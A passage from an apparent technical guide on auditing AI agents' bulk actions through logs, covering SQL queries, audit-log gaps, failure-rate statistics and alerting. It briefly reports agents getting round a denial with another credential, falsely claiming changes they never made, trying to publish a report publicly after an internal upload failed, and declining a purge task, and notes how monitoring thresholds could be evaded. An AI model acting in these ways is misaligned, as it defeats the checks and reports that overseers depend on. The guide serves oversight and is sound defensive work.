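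WHERE d.outcome = 'denied'
  AND s.outcome = 'succeeded';
```

| item_id | refused | accepted | delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| acct-27504 | svc-archive | svc-billing | 06:41:09 |

The billing agent's credential was used to archive one of the 96 refused accounts nearly seven hours after the refusal. An employee may have finished the work properly, or an agent may have found a way around the rule. The query misses cases where the original credential succeeded after someone widened its permissions, and cases where an agent deleted an account because it could not archive it. Removing the `action_type` condition catches these deletions but returns more harmless rows.

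### Why a correct-looking query can be wrong

All of these queries can run without an error and still give a wrong answer. The most common cause is probably retries. The agent tried the 30 unknown accounts twice, so a plain count of `items` gives 4,210 accounts, 60 of them unknown. A count of `final_items` gives the correct totals of 4,180 accounts, 30 of them unknown.

Logging systems also deliver the same record more than once. Office 365 IT Pros' *Search-UnifiedAuditLog Updated to Make Large Searches Easier to Manage* (2026) tested the command that administrators use to search the Microsoft 365 audit log. The command returned 54,127 records, but only 48,541 were unique, so about one in ten was a duplicate. Each Microsoft record has a unique identifier, which can serve as the `record_id` so that the database rejects duplicates.

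CloudTrail gives every event an `eventID`, which AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* suggests using as a primary key. But when one AWS account uses an encryption key that belongs to another, each account gets its own event for the same action, with its own `eventID`. A company that merges both accounts' logs has to compare the `sharedEventID` field or it will count the action twice. CloudTrail can also send a correction that refers to an earlier event, and the software that loads the logs should treat it as an update to that event.

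A job can be missing from every report if its records arrive late. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes for the company's main services but doesn't guarantee it. *Audit and Logging*, from the Australian cyber security agency ASD, puts the delay at 30 minutes to 24 hours. Google's *Data retention and lag times* says that in rare cases the company's business software may not report an event.

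If the archiving job had run in Microsoft 365, a nightly 03:00 report covering events since the previous report could have missed it. The job ended at 02:11, so its records might not have arrived by 03:00, and the next night's report would cover only events after that time. Selecting new records by `received_at` avoids this, as does having each report cover the last two days.

According to Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API reference*, the start and end times in a request for audit records refer to when the records became available rather than when the events occurred, and a later batch can contain earlier events. Microsoft says that if a request covers more than 24 hours, any results could be partial and developers should disregard them.

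CloudTrail sorts its files into folders by day, but an event shortly before midnight may appear in the next day's folder, so AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* recommends searching both days. Records in the files are in no meaningful order, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, so building a timeline requires sorting them.

Time zones cause a similar error. Most logs use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). For a manager in New York, the archiving job ended at 22:11 on 13 September, but the log shows 02:11 on 14 September. Microsoft treats a date without a time as midnight, so if she searched its log from 13 to 14 September, the search would stop about two hours before the job ended. A search from the 14th to the 14th would return nothing. The queries in this section specify the time zone and end just before the next day begins.

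A query can also return nothing because an event has been renamed. Practical 365's *Returning Limited Search Results Might Catch You Out* found that Microsoft had renamed the event for deleting a file from FileDeleted to FileRecycled without telling customers. Scripts that searched for the old name returned no deletions. A misspelled name has the same effect in Microsoft's search tool. It helps to check monthly that every action type in a saved query has recently returned a record, and to look into any that hasn't.

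Two people can run the same query and get different totals. In Microsoft's system, an administrator responsible for only part of the company can't see certain activities, including changes to mailbox settings.

Vendors' sample queries need to be checked for how they handle bulk actions. AWS's query for failed access to stored files includes failures of the single-object delete call but not the bulk one, and it ends with `LIMIT 100`. If an agent's requests were refused 4,000 times, a reviewer would see only the latest 100 refusals and might think there were no others. AWS's query for deletions includes both kinds of call but, according to a comment in the query, leaves the object name empty for bulk calls. CloudTrail now also logs each object in a bulk deletion, so a count of the rows would include both the bulk calls and the objects they deleted. Deleting 4,180 files would take at least five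 bulk calls, so the count would be at least 4,185.

A long list can also be missing from an otherwise intact record. CloudTrail normally omits the contents of the request field if they exceed 100 kilobytes. A call with 4,180 identifiers of 36 characters each would exceed that limit, and a search for one of those identifiers would find nothing.

### A search that stopped at 120 records

The best-documented silent limit is in Microsoft's Search-UnifiedAuditLog command. In August 2023, Practical 365 used it to search a full day and asked for up to 5,000 records. The command returned only 120, covering a little over three hours, and gave no warning. With the parameter `SessionCommand ReturnLargeSet`, the same search returned 1,526.

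The command had worked without that parameter for years, so the damage was hard to notice. One reader of the article had worried about an apparent fall in the use of Power BI, Microsoft's reporting software, before learning that the search had changed. Many companies also use the command to copy records into their own security systems. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* pointed out that those copies might have large gaps from August onwards. Microsoft published a notice about the problem on 29 November, about three months after the test.

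Microsoft has since documented the limit in *Search-UnifiedAuditLog*. The command returns up to 100 records by default, or up to 50,000 in no particular order with `ReturnLargeSet`. Another setting sorts the records by date but stops at 5,000. If a script switches between these two settings in one session, the limit becomes 10,000. An administrator who ran the command with the default settings after an agent had deleted 4,180 files would see at most 100 of the deletions.

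Even a search within these limits can miss records. When Microsoft announced the HighCompleteness switch, which makes a search more complete but slower, it acknowledged that very large searches can time out and "may miss some results" (quoted in Office 365 IT Pros, *Search-UnifiedAuditLog Gets High Completeness Capability*, 2024). Microsoft planned to turn the switch on permanently from January 2025 but postponed this after customers complained about speed (Microsoft, *Change in behavior of the HighCompleteness parameter in the Search-UnifiedAuditLog cmdlet*, 2024). For an investigation, the slower search is the better choice.

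In May 2026, Microsoft also changed ResultCount, a number the command returns with each record. It used to be the total that a search would find, but it is now a running count of the records retrieved so far, according to Microsoft's *Update to ResultCount parameter in the Search-UnifiedAuditLog cmdlet* (2026). A new property, `moreRecordsAvailable`, is true while records remain and false when the search has finished. Test output from Office 365 IT Pros confirms this, although one sentence in the article swaps true and false.

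Scripts that treat ResultCount as the total may now stop too early. For example, the pre-change version of the script in Microsoft's *Use a PowerShell script to search the audit log* fetches 5,000 records at a time and moves on when the last record's number equals ResultCount. If the running count is 5,000 after the first page, the script will report success and skip the remaining records. This won't happen every time, because in the published test the count was already 5,752 on the first record.

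Microsoft's audit portal isn't a reliable check on the results of the query command. Office 365 IT Pros' *Handling the Too Many Retries Error and Dealing with Odd Numbers* (2024) found that the portal showed a wrong count, and that the only way to learn the real number was to fetch the records.

A safer script searches an hour at a time, with a new session identifier for each hour, and keeps fetching until `moreRecordsAvailable` is false. It then removes duplicates and sorts the remaining records. If a search returns exactly 50,000 records, Microsoft advises splitting the period and searching again, since some records are probably missing.

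A reviewer needs the job record to know how many audit records there should be. If it lists 4,180 planned deletions and the search returns 120, the reviewer should suspect the search first.

### Report, alert or investigation

A query belongs in an alert if someone can still limit the harm and most of its results deserve attention. A daily report suits patterns that only a person who knows the business can judge. Queries that return thousands of rows or follow one employee should wait for an investigation.

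| Query | Best use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All bulk actions | Daily report | A manager may notice a job that nobody should have run |
| Four counts side by side | Daily report, with an alert if planned exceeds approved | Staff may still be able to stop the job |
| Loops | Alert | No approval step may have seen the total |
| No final record | Alert for exports and deletions, daily report for the rest | A lost export can expose customers |
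| Denied, then succeeded | Daily report at first | Employees often finish refused work legitimately |
| Items outside the approved list | Investigation | The counts give the first warning |
| One person's activity | Investigation | Routine use would amount to staff surveillance |
| Restore list | Investigation | Nobody needs it until something has gone wrong |

*M365 Exchange Mailbox Items Accessed Excessively* (2025), a rule from the search and security software company Elastic, shows the compromises in a real alert. It fires when one Microsoft record covers at least 250 accessed emails, or when Microsoft has stopped recording access because there was too much of it. The rule selects records by when they reached Elastic, so it still counts late ones. After an alert, it doesn't fire again for the same mailbox for 24 hours.

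Elastic labels the rule "Noise: High" and warns that data migrations and busy helpdesk staff can trigger it. An agent that sorts a shared mailbox would probably trigger it every day. The 24-hour silence makes the repeated alerts bearable, but it would also hide an attacker who arrived an hour after the agent. An agent that read 240 emails in each of a hundred mailboxes would never reach the threshold.

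Companies that keep job records can reduce unnecessary alerts by ignoring bursts of activity on items covered by an approved job and alerting on everything else. The alert must check each item against the job's list, because checking only the job identifier would have missed the 180 extra accounts.

### Speed and cost

A company with a hundred jobs the size of the archiving job each day collects about 153 million item records a year. Without an index, the database might read all of them to find the 4,210 that belong to one job. An index is a sorted list that leads straight to the matching rows. Three on `items` and one on `jobs` cover most of the queries in this section:

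```sql
CREATE INDEX ON items (job_id, item_id, attempt);
CREATE INDEX ON items (item_id, event_time);
CREATE INDEX ON items (credential, event_time);
CREATE INDEX ON jobs (delegator, started_at);
```

The first index is for managers looking up a job, and the second is for clerks looking up a single customer. The other two are for searches for a person, but the database may not use them well when the query combines both conditions with `OR`. Running a separate query for each condition usually helps. Every index takes up space and slows writes slightly. At an assumed 60 bytes per entry, each index on `items` would add about 9 gigabytes a year to the 305 gigabytes of records, which seems reasonable for getting answers in seconds.

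Some companies leave the log in cloud storage and search the files directly with a service such as Amazon Athena. Athena charges $5 per terabyte that a query reads, so the way a company divides the files affects the cost of each search. AWS recommends dividing them by account, region and day, and naming all three in every query. A reviewer must then list every region where an agent might have worked, or the search will miss part of its activity.

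Reading the whole year's 305 gigabytes, uncompressed, would cost about $1.50, which is trivial for one investigation. An alert that read all of it every five minutes would cost about $440 a day, or about $1.20 a day if it read only one day's files.

Dividing the files by day works well for looking up a job, because the job record gives the dates to search. It doesn't help when a customer asks what agents have done to her account over the past five years. That search has to read every file, so a company that expects many such requests should keep the item records in an indexed database.

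## Measuring failure rates by action type

The tables used for queries can also show how often each action type fails. Two analysts can get different failure rates from the same log if they count items differently.

### The formula

```text
attempted    = succeeded + skipped + denied + error + unknown
failure rate = (denied + error + unknown) / attempted
```

Each item counts once, with the outcome of its last attempt. In the archiving job, 167 of 4,180 accounts were unsuccessful, a failure rate of 4.0%. The company should always report the three parts next to the total: 2.3% denied, 1.0% error and 0.7% unknown. If all 167 accounts were unknown, the rate would still be 4.0%, but staff would have to look up 167 accounts instead of 30. After a denial, staff need to consider whether the agent should have the permission, while an error usually needs a technical repair.

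Once a job starts, every item in its target set counts as attempted, including items with no recorded outcome, which are counted as unknown. If those items were left out, a crash halfway through a job might not affect the failure rate.

A job that never starts has no attempted items. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused in all three runs to begin a task to purge data. A company should count such refusals separately, as a share of requested jobs.

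Counting attempts instead of items would include the 30 retries and raise the archiving job's rate to 4.7%. But counting only each item's last attempt can hide failures that a retry fixed. A tool that fails half the time on the first try and always works on the second has an item failure rate of zero, so engineers should also track the failure rate of first attempts.

The failure rate for this job is 4.0% with or without the skipped accounts, but they would make a large difference if the company immediately ran the job again. Assuming the 42 skipped accounts were already archived, the second run would skip 4,035 accounts, including the 22 that turned out to be archived even though the system had not responded. If the other 145 all failed again, the failure rate would be 3.5% with skipped accounts in the denominator and 100% without them. The report should therefore also include the number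 of skipped items.

The discovery about those 22 accounts also lowers the first job's rate to 3.5%, which the company should publish as a separate, corrected figure.

This query calculates the three parts for each action type:

```sql
SELECT f.action_type,
       count(DISTINCT f.job_id) AS jobs,
       count(*) AS attempted,
       round(100.0 * count(*) FILTER (WHERE f.outcome = 'denied')
             / count(*), 1) AS denied_pct,
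       round(100.0 * count(*) FILTER (WHERE f.outcome = 'error')
             / count(*), 1) AS error_pct,
       round(100.0 * count(*) FILTER (WHERE f.outcome = 'unknown')
             / count(*), 1) AS unknown_pct
FROM final_items f
JOIN jobs j ON j.job_id = f.job_id
WHERE j.started_at >= '2026-09-14 00:00+00'
  AND j.started_at <  '2026-09-15 00:00+00'
GROUP BY f.action_type;
```

The row for archiving looks like this:

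| action_type | jobs | attempted | denied_pct | error_pct | unknown_pct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| archive_account | 1 | 4180 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The query selects jobs by their start time, so a job that runs past midnight isn't split across two days. It counts only items that have a row in the log, so the analyst has to add any missing ones. Calls without a job identifier don't appear in `final_items` and need a separate count.

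### Why the job's status gives a different rate

The receiving system reported the archiving job as "completed", so the failure rate based on job status is zero out of one. It would still be zero after ten such jobs, which together would contain more than a thousand failures.

Counting a job as failed if any item in it fails isn't much better, because the failure rate would mostly reflect job size. Even if only one item in 10,000 failed, independently of the others, about a third of jobs this size would contain a failure.

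Job-level rates suit things that happen once per job. A company might track the share of jobs that crashed, or the share whose target set was larger than the approved list.

### What a small number of attempts can show

Suppose the company has 30 days of records for three action types. The numbers are invented.

| Action type | Attempted | Unsuccessful | Failure rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
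| change_role | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 2.3% to 10.5% |
| delete_volume | 14 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 19% |
| archive_account | 41,800 in 10 jobs | 1,672 | 4.0% | 2.0% to 7.7% |

If the log is complete, the company knows exactly what happened in those 30 days. The range estimates the underlying failure rate, which the company needs to predict next month's failures or judge whether a new version of the agent is worse. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

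The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For change_role, that gives 1.1% to 8.9%. For delete_volume, it gives 0% to 0%, but 14 successful deletions don't prove that the next one can't fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated results from language models. With 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small samples of independent results.

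In the Wilson formula, p is the observed rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

```text
centre     = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )
interval   = centre ± half-width
```

For change_role, p is 0.05 and n is 120. The interval is centred at 6.4% with a half-width of 4.1%, so it runs from 2.3% to 10.5%. It extends further above the observed rate than below it, which makes sense because a rate can't fall below zero.

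When nothing has failed, the useful question is how high the true rate could still be. A one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which a run of n successes would have only a 5% chance:

```text
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For 14 deletions, the bound is 19%. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 deletions in a row without a failure. At 14 a month, that would take almost two years, and the agent's model would probably have changed several times by then.

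### Items that fail together

The formulas above assume that each item succeeds or fails independently. With 41,800 archived accounts, they give a narrow interval of 3.8% to 4.2%. But the accounts were archived in ten jobs, and those in the same job share a query, a credential and a database connection. One expired token can make thousands of them fail at once.

The within-job correlation measures how alike the outcomes in one job are. It is 0 if the job makes no difference and 1 if every job succeeds or fails as a whole. With m items per job and a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is:

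```text
design effect    = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective sample = n / design effect
```

For jobs of 4,180 accounts and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 210, so the 41,800 accounts contain as much information about the failure rate as 199 independent ones. The Wilson formula with n = 199 gives an interval of 2.0% to 7.7%, about 14 times as wide as the first.

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that the failure rates of individual jobs have a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points around the 4.0% average. Most jobs might have hardly any failures while one or two have more than 10%. Because the jobs are so large, a correlation of just 0.001 would still cut the effective sample to about 8,100.

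Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions often refer to one passage of text. He calculates the standard error from the data without assuming a correlation:

```text
SE² = simple SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)
```

For the archiving jobs, s is 1 for an unsuccessful account and 0 for any other, and s̄ is the average. The sum covers all ordered pairs of different accounts in the same job. If accounts in a job tend to fail together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was about three times the simple one. Miller also advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of items, so the company should write "41,800 accounts in 10 jobs".

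Ten jobs are few for any of these corrections, and the correlation is hard to estimate from so little data. A standard calculation that uses only the ten job rates gives a range of roughly 0.9% to 7.1%, noticeably lower than 2.0% to 7.7%. Bowyer and colleagues found that, with few data points, neither the simple method nor Miller's correction gave reliable intervals for grouped data. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable ones at every sample size. A company without a statistician can list the ten job rates, which would also show whether one bad job caused most of the failures.

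### How the total can improve while every type gets worse

An agent's overall failure rate depends on what it was asked to do as well as on how well it did it. Suppose an agent carries out two types of action over two weeks:

| Action type | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| update_account | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 270 of 9,000 (3%) |
| issue_refund | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Total | 120 of 2,000 (6.0%) | 390 of 10,000 (3.9%) |

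Both types of action fail more often in week 2, but the overall failure rate falls by about a third because the agent did many more of the easy updates. A manager who sees only the bottom row might think the agent has improved and let it issue larger refunds.

The company should therefore report each action type separately. If a board wants a single number, the company can give it a weighted average of the rates. With equal weights for the two types, the average rises from 6.0% in week 1 to 7.5% in week 2, as it should. The company should choose the weights before seeing the results and keep them the same from month to month.

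The same effect can appear within an action type. If archive_account covers both a well-kept customer database and an old one full of locked records, a shift of work between them will change the action's failure rate. Splitting the results by target system would reveal this, but it leaves fewer items in each group and widens the intervals. It is probably best to start with the action type and split further only when a rate changes and nobody can explain why.

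A model's good results on one type of work are also weak evidence of how it will perform on another. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* reports that models that never failed on patient-record tickets or refunds often failed with confidential fields and with documents that contained planted instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern.

### Deciding when a rate needs attention

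The simplest alert triggers when the failure rate exceeds a fixed limit, such as 5% of items. This is easy to understand, but it handles small numbers badly. A single failure in ten role changes would exceed the limit, while the archiving job, with 167 failures, would stay below it. Also requiring a minimum number of failures helps avoid alerts for single failures in small batches.

Checking a strict limit over short periods also produces needless alerts. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives the example of a service that is allowed to fail on 0.1% of requests over 30 days. An alert that compares every ten-minute period with that figure could fire 144 times a day even though the service meets its monthly target.

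Fixed limits are more useful for stopping a job while it runs, as Amazon's S3 service does. A company could set a stricter limit in its own software than Amazon's, such as pausing a job if the failure rate reaches 10% after the first 100 items.

#### Control charts

A control chart shows whether a rate has moved outside its usual range. Factories have used such charts for about a century. The analyst takes the average rate p from a normal period and draws limits three standard errors on either side:

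```text
limits = p ± 3 × √( p(1 − p)/n )
```

If change_role fails 5% of the time and the agent makes 30 role changes a week, the upper limit is 16.9%, so it would take at least six failures in a week to trigger an alert.

The formula again assumes that items fail independently. For a job of 4,180 accounts with an average rate of 4.0%, the limits are 3.1% and 4.9%. If the within-job correlation were 0.05, most jobs would fall outside them. The analyst should instead treat each job's rate as one measurement and set the limits from the variation between jobs. If the job rates had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, the upper limit would be about 17%.

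A rate that falls suddenly deserves a look too. The software may have stopped logging errors, for example.

#### Error budgets

An error budget is the number of failures a company is willing to accept over a period. If it accepts a 5% failure rate for archiving and expects 41,800 accounts a month, the budget is 2,090 failures. The burn rate shows how fast the failures are using it up:

```text
burn rate    = observed failure rate / accepted failure rate
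budget spent = burn rate × length of window / length of period
```

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly the whole period. For the service with a 0.1% limit, a failure rate of 1% is a burn rate of 10 and uses up the 30-day budget in three days.

As a starting point, Google recommends alerting someone immediately when a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget in one hour (a burn rate of 14.4) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). A service that uses 10% in three days needs only a ticket for the next working day. Google also recommends checking a second window, one-twelfth as long, so that the alert stops soon after the problem does.

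These burn rates assume a steady flow of requests, but bulk jobs don't arrive that way. The archiving job's failure rate of 4.0% is below the accepted 5%, so its burn rate is only 0.8. According to the formula, an hour at that rate would use about 0.1% of the monthly budget. The job's 167 failures actually used 8% of it, because the job processed a tenth of the month's accounts in that hour. For bulk actions, dividing the number of failures by the budget works better.

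Rare actions cause a different problem. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour and the same 0.1% limit. One failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and would trigger an alert immediately. (Google's text gives this as a burn rate of 1,000, but 10% divided by 0.1% is 100.)

One of Google's remedies is to combine related services to get larger numbers. For agents, this could mean combining role changes in several systems that share a login service, though a complete failure in one small system might then go unnoticed. Another remedy is to send artificial requests, such as changing the role of a test account every hour. Google warns that successful test requests can hide failures that affect real users, so test items should have a label that keeps them out of the failure rate.

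#### Learned baselines

Some products calculate the normal level themselves. CloudTrail Insights compares the current number of calls and errors in an AWS account with past activity and creates an event when they differ too much. It originally covered only management events, such as changes to an account's settings. On 20 November, AWS announced that it now also covers data events, so it can detect a sudden increase in deletions of S3 objects (AWS, 2025).

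According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail Insights* (2025), customers must turn on both Insights and data event logging, and Insights costs extra. For data events, Insights works only on trails, which deliver logs to storage, not on event data stores, which hold logs for searching. It also analyses each region separately, so an agent that spreads its deletions across several regions would cause a smaller increase in each.

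AWS uses "error rate" to mean the number of errors per minute, not the share of calls that fail. If an agent made twice as many calls and the same share failed, this rate would double. A company that wants the failure rate as defined here has to calculate it from the log.

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails* defines the baseline as the average over at least the seven days before the unusual activity. An agent's monthly archiving job would look unusual every time, because the previous week would contain no such job. If an agent deletes thousands of files every night, those deletions would become part of the baseline, and a few hundred more might go unnoticed.

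A very low baseline can also make a small increase look large. In AWS's sample event, the normal level is 0.0000882 calls a minute and the unusual level is 0.6, which over the sample's periods means one call in nearly eight days followed by three calls in five minutes. That may well be worth an alert for a rare action, but readers should check the counts before concluding that activity rose several thousandfold.

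Each event lists the top identities, programs and error codes by activity, up to five of each. If several agents share the identity svc-archive, they will appear only under that name. The announcement refers to calls, so it isn't clear whether Insights would count a bulk call that deletes 1,000 objects once or 1,000 times. An administrator can test this with harmless files.

#### Matching the method to the action

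| Kind of action | Example | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and reversible | archive_account | A pause limit during the job, a control chart across jobs, a monthly error budget |
| Rare and mostly reversible | change_role | A person looks at every failure, with a control chart over longer periods |
| Irreversible | delete_volume, export_contact | Approval and a size limit before the action runs, with an alert only as a backup |

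A learned baseline can help with all three, mainly by catching activity that nobody thought to write a rule for.

Irreversible actions need a control that can block them before they run, because an alert comes too late. Suppose an agent deletes a storage volume in nine seconds. An alert on the failure rate would not fire, because the deletion succeeded. An alert on the number of deletions could fire, but only after the log entry arrived, and someone would then have to read the alert. Google makes a similar point about a service that must work 99.999% of the time. A complete outage would use up its allowed downtime for the month in 26 seconds, which is less time than many monitoring systems take to collect a single measurement.

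Google addresses this by designing the service so that a complete outage is very unlikely, for example by releasing a change to 1% of users first. The budget then lasts 43 minutes. A company could similarly run a bulk action on 42 of the 4,180 accounts, then pause while someone checks them. A single storage volume can't be divided this way, so the gateway has to refuse delete_volume until a person has approved that particular volume. A waiting period between the request and the permanent deletion adds protection by giving someone time to act on an alert.

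### Published failure rates

Measured failure rates from deployed agents seem to be scarce, and the available ones count different things.

*What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal*, by Aident AI, gives the closest figure to an action-level failure rate. Aident AI sells software that connects agents to other applications. Over 13 days in August 2026, its customers' agents ran 4,187 actions, of which 910 (21.7%) failed. The company excluded its own staff and counted each execution once, by its latest outcome.

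| Recorded cause | Executions | Share of all executions |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | 770 | 18.4% |
| Insufficient credits | 56 | 1.3% |
| Missing integration | 46 | 1.1% |
| Risk acknowledgement required | 29 | 0.7% |
| Action not found | 9 | 0.2% |

The 29 executions that needed someone to acknowledge a risk would count as denied under the definition used here, and those with missing credits or integrations might too. Nobody can count the unknown outcomes, because Aident AI left out executions that never reported an end and notes that "action error" can include actions that may have gone through. The true share of items without a confirmed success could therefore be higher than 21.7%.

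The daily success rate ranged from 52.2% to 94.5%, and the worst days also had fewer executions. Aident AI warns against treating the result as an industry-wide rate. It doesn't publish separate rates for the 133 actions in the data, and those would have been imprecise. If executions were spread evenly, each action would have about 31, so a rate of 22% would have a Wilson interval of roughly 11% to 39%.

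Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses a much larger sample of more than a thousand customers. In February 2026, 5% of calls to language models failed, 60% of them because the customer had exceeded a usage limit. In March, 2% failed, almost a third of them for the same reason. These calls are requests to the model, made before an agent has touched any records. Their failures can explain why a job stopped halfway, but they don't measure how often archiving an account fails.

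*Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed workshops in which curators of biological databases used a coding agent. The 153 session logs contained 5,816 tool calls, about 38 per session, and 75 sessions (49%) had at least one classified failure. If calls failed independently, a failure rate of just under 2% per call would produce that result, which is close to Datadog's 2%. However, the classified failures also included problems with the agent's behaviour, so the workshop and Datadog rates don't measure the same thing.

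Benchmarks are more useful for comparing action types, although researchers choose the tasks and no real records are at stake. *BankerToolBench* (2026) gave agents investment banking tasks, and *GameLogicBench* (2026) had them program games. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured agents' tool use on several existing benchmarks, including GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

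| Source | Denominator | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| *BankerToolBench* | Executed calls, by tool | Terminal commands 11.0%, company filings 5.2%, file operations 0.3% |
| *BankerToolBench* | Executed calls, by model | From 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *GameLogicBench* | Terminal commands, by model | 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.1% for Claude Opus 5 |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | File reads on GAIA | 48.9% and 32.1% for two versions of Google's Gemma |

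In the banking benchmark, terminal commands failed almost 40 times as often as file operations, so a single average for all tools wouldn't describe either accurately. The causes also differ by tool. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), another benchmark, 59.5% of failed file calls involved a missing file or path, whereas every failed messaging call resulted from an error in the tool itself. These figures are shares of each tool's failures, so they don't show which tool failed more often.

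A low failure rate for calls doesn't mean the agent did its job. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks in ServiceNow, a system companies use for internal requests. Calls failed about as often in tasks the agent completed as in those it didn't. The agent usually recovered from a failed call, and the failed tasks went wrong for other reasons.

Some failures go uncounted because the call looks successful. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 scientific tools and found 91 cases in which information or a function was missing and neither the agent nor the user was notified. Most of the faults were in the tools' own interfaces or in the code that connected them to the agent. The study counted faults, not calls, so it can't show how often an agent would encounter one. But its findings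 mean that a failure rate based on status codes is probably too low.

An agent can also claim a change it never made. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* found such false claims in 290 of the 918 runs that broke its rules. If the agent made no call, the log has no failed item to count. Only a comparison with the target system's records would reveal the missing change.

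## What failure patterns say about weak controls

A failure rate can suggest that a control is weak, but only testing the control can confirm it, because several causes can produce the same rate. If denials for archive_account rise from 1% to 3%, someone may have tightened a rule, the agent may have started choosing the wrong accounts, or an administrator may have removed a permission the agent needs. A reviewer can narrow these down by checking which accounts the system refused to archive, then try the control on a harmless test item.

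### What went wrong in the archiving job

The error codes show that all 96 denials came from one rule, which protects accounts under legal hold. A legal hold is a duty to preserve records for a lawsuit or an investigation. It differs from the on_hold status for unpaid bills, which didn't stop the agent from archiving account 20931. The block probably worked, and the selection step probably didn't check for legal holds. The logged query supports this, since its only condition is the date of the last login. A tester can confirm it by putting an inactive test account under legal hold and checking whether the query still selects it.

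Approval did not prevent the problem either. The manager had approved archiving 92 of the 96 accounts under legal hold, and only the other 4 were outside the approved list. The stored copy of her screen would show whether she could have known about the holds.

The block itself may also be incomplete, because account 27504, one of the 96, was later archived with the billing agent's credential. A lawyer may have lifted the hold by then, or the rule may apply only to svc-archive. The tester should therefore try to archive the held test account with every credential that has permission to archive accounts.

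All 41 errors have the same code, which means the record had changed after the software finalized the target list. The change times in the database confirm that the list was stale for each account. A stale list can also cause mistakes that produce no error. If the database doesn't treat a login as a change to the record, the agent would have archived a customer who had logged in an hour earlier, and it would have recorded the action as a success.

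The 30 unknown outcomes began as timeouts, which no company can prevent entirely. The weakness is that the software stopped after the second attempt without checking the account's status, which left 22 archived accounts without a confirmed result. A developer can test a fix by making the tool archive a test account and then drop its response.

The 180 extra accounts show that nothing tied the approval to a list of accounts. No outcome class means "succeeded without approval", so the 171 extras that the agent archived count as successes. The 180 extras had a failure rate of 3.9%, compared with 4.0% for the 4,000 approved accounts, so someone who looked only at failure rates could not tell that the manager never saw the extras.

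### Common patterns and how to test them

Most patterns in a log have a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Pattern | Rival explanations | Next test | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many denials | The agent selects items it may not touch, or a rule blocks legitimate work | Group the denials by rule and check a few items by hand | Correct the selection or the rule |
| No denials at all | The agent stays within its limits, or nothing can refuse it, or the log omits refusals | Attempt a forbidden action on a test item | Add a rule, narrow the permissions or log refusals |
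| Repeated attempts after a denial | The agent looks for a permitted method, or for a way around the rule | Check whether the later attempt would have had the same effect | Pause the job after a set number of denials |
| Near-universal approval within seconds | The requests are harmless, or the approver doesn't read them | Plant a wrong item that software blocks after approval | Ask less often and show the effects |
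| Frequent reversals | The agent chooses badly, or staff notice mistakes early | Read the reasons for a sample of reversals | Improve the preview or start with a small batch |
| Unknown outcomes | The network failed briefly, or the software never checks results | Look up the current state of each item | Look up results automatically before any retry |
| The agent's report differs from the target system | The agent claimed a change it never made, a tool returned a false success, or another program made changes | Compare the lists item by item | Write the report from the target system's records |

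A log without denials is easy to misread, because it may mean only that the system had almost no way to block an action. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 hosts, the programs that run an agent and connect it to tools, and found that 32 had no approval step for destructive tools. On those hosts, the servers that provide the tools asked the user for approval in only 3.3% of the combinations of host and tool. A company could run such a host for a year without seeing a denial in its log.

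The same paper shows how many denials could be equally uninformative. Suppose every destructive tool without its own channel to the user refused to run unless it could ask through the host. Across all 41 hosts, 79.4% of the combinations would end in a refusal, whatever the agent was trying to do, because most hosts don't display the question.

An agent that tries again after a denial may be doing what its developers intended. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent approves or denies requests from the coding agent Codex. After a denial, Codex is told to find a "materially safer path" or to stop and ask the user. Anyone reviewing the audit trail therefore needs to compare the effects of the two attempts, which may be different types of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a Claude model that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and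 then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A search for repeated uploads would not have connected the two actions, though a search for the file might have.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle such requests. They recommend letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach. Logging which one the user rejected would make the agent's later attempts easier to judge, because trying another method is acceptable only if the user rejected a single action.

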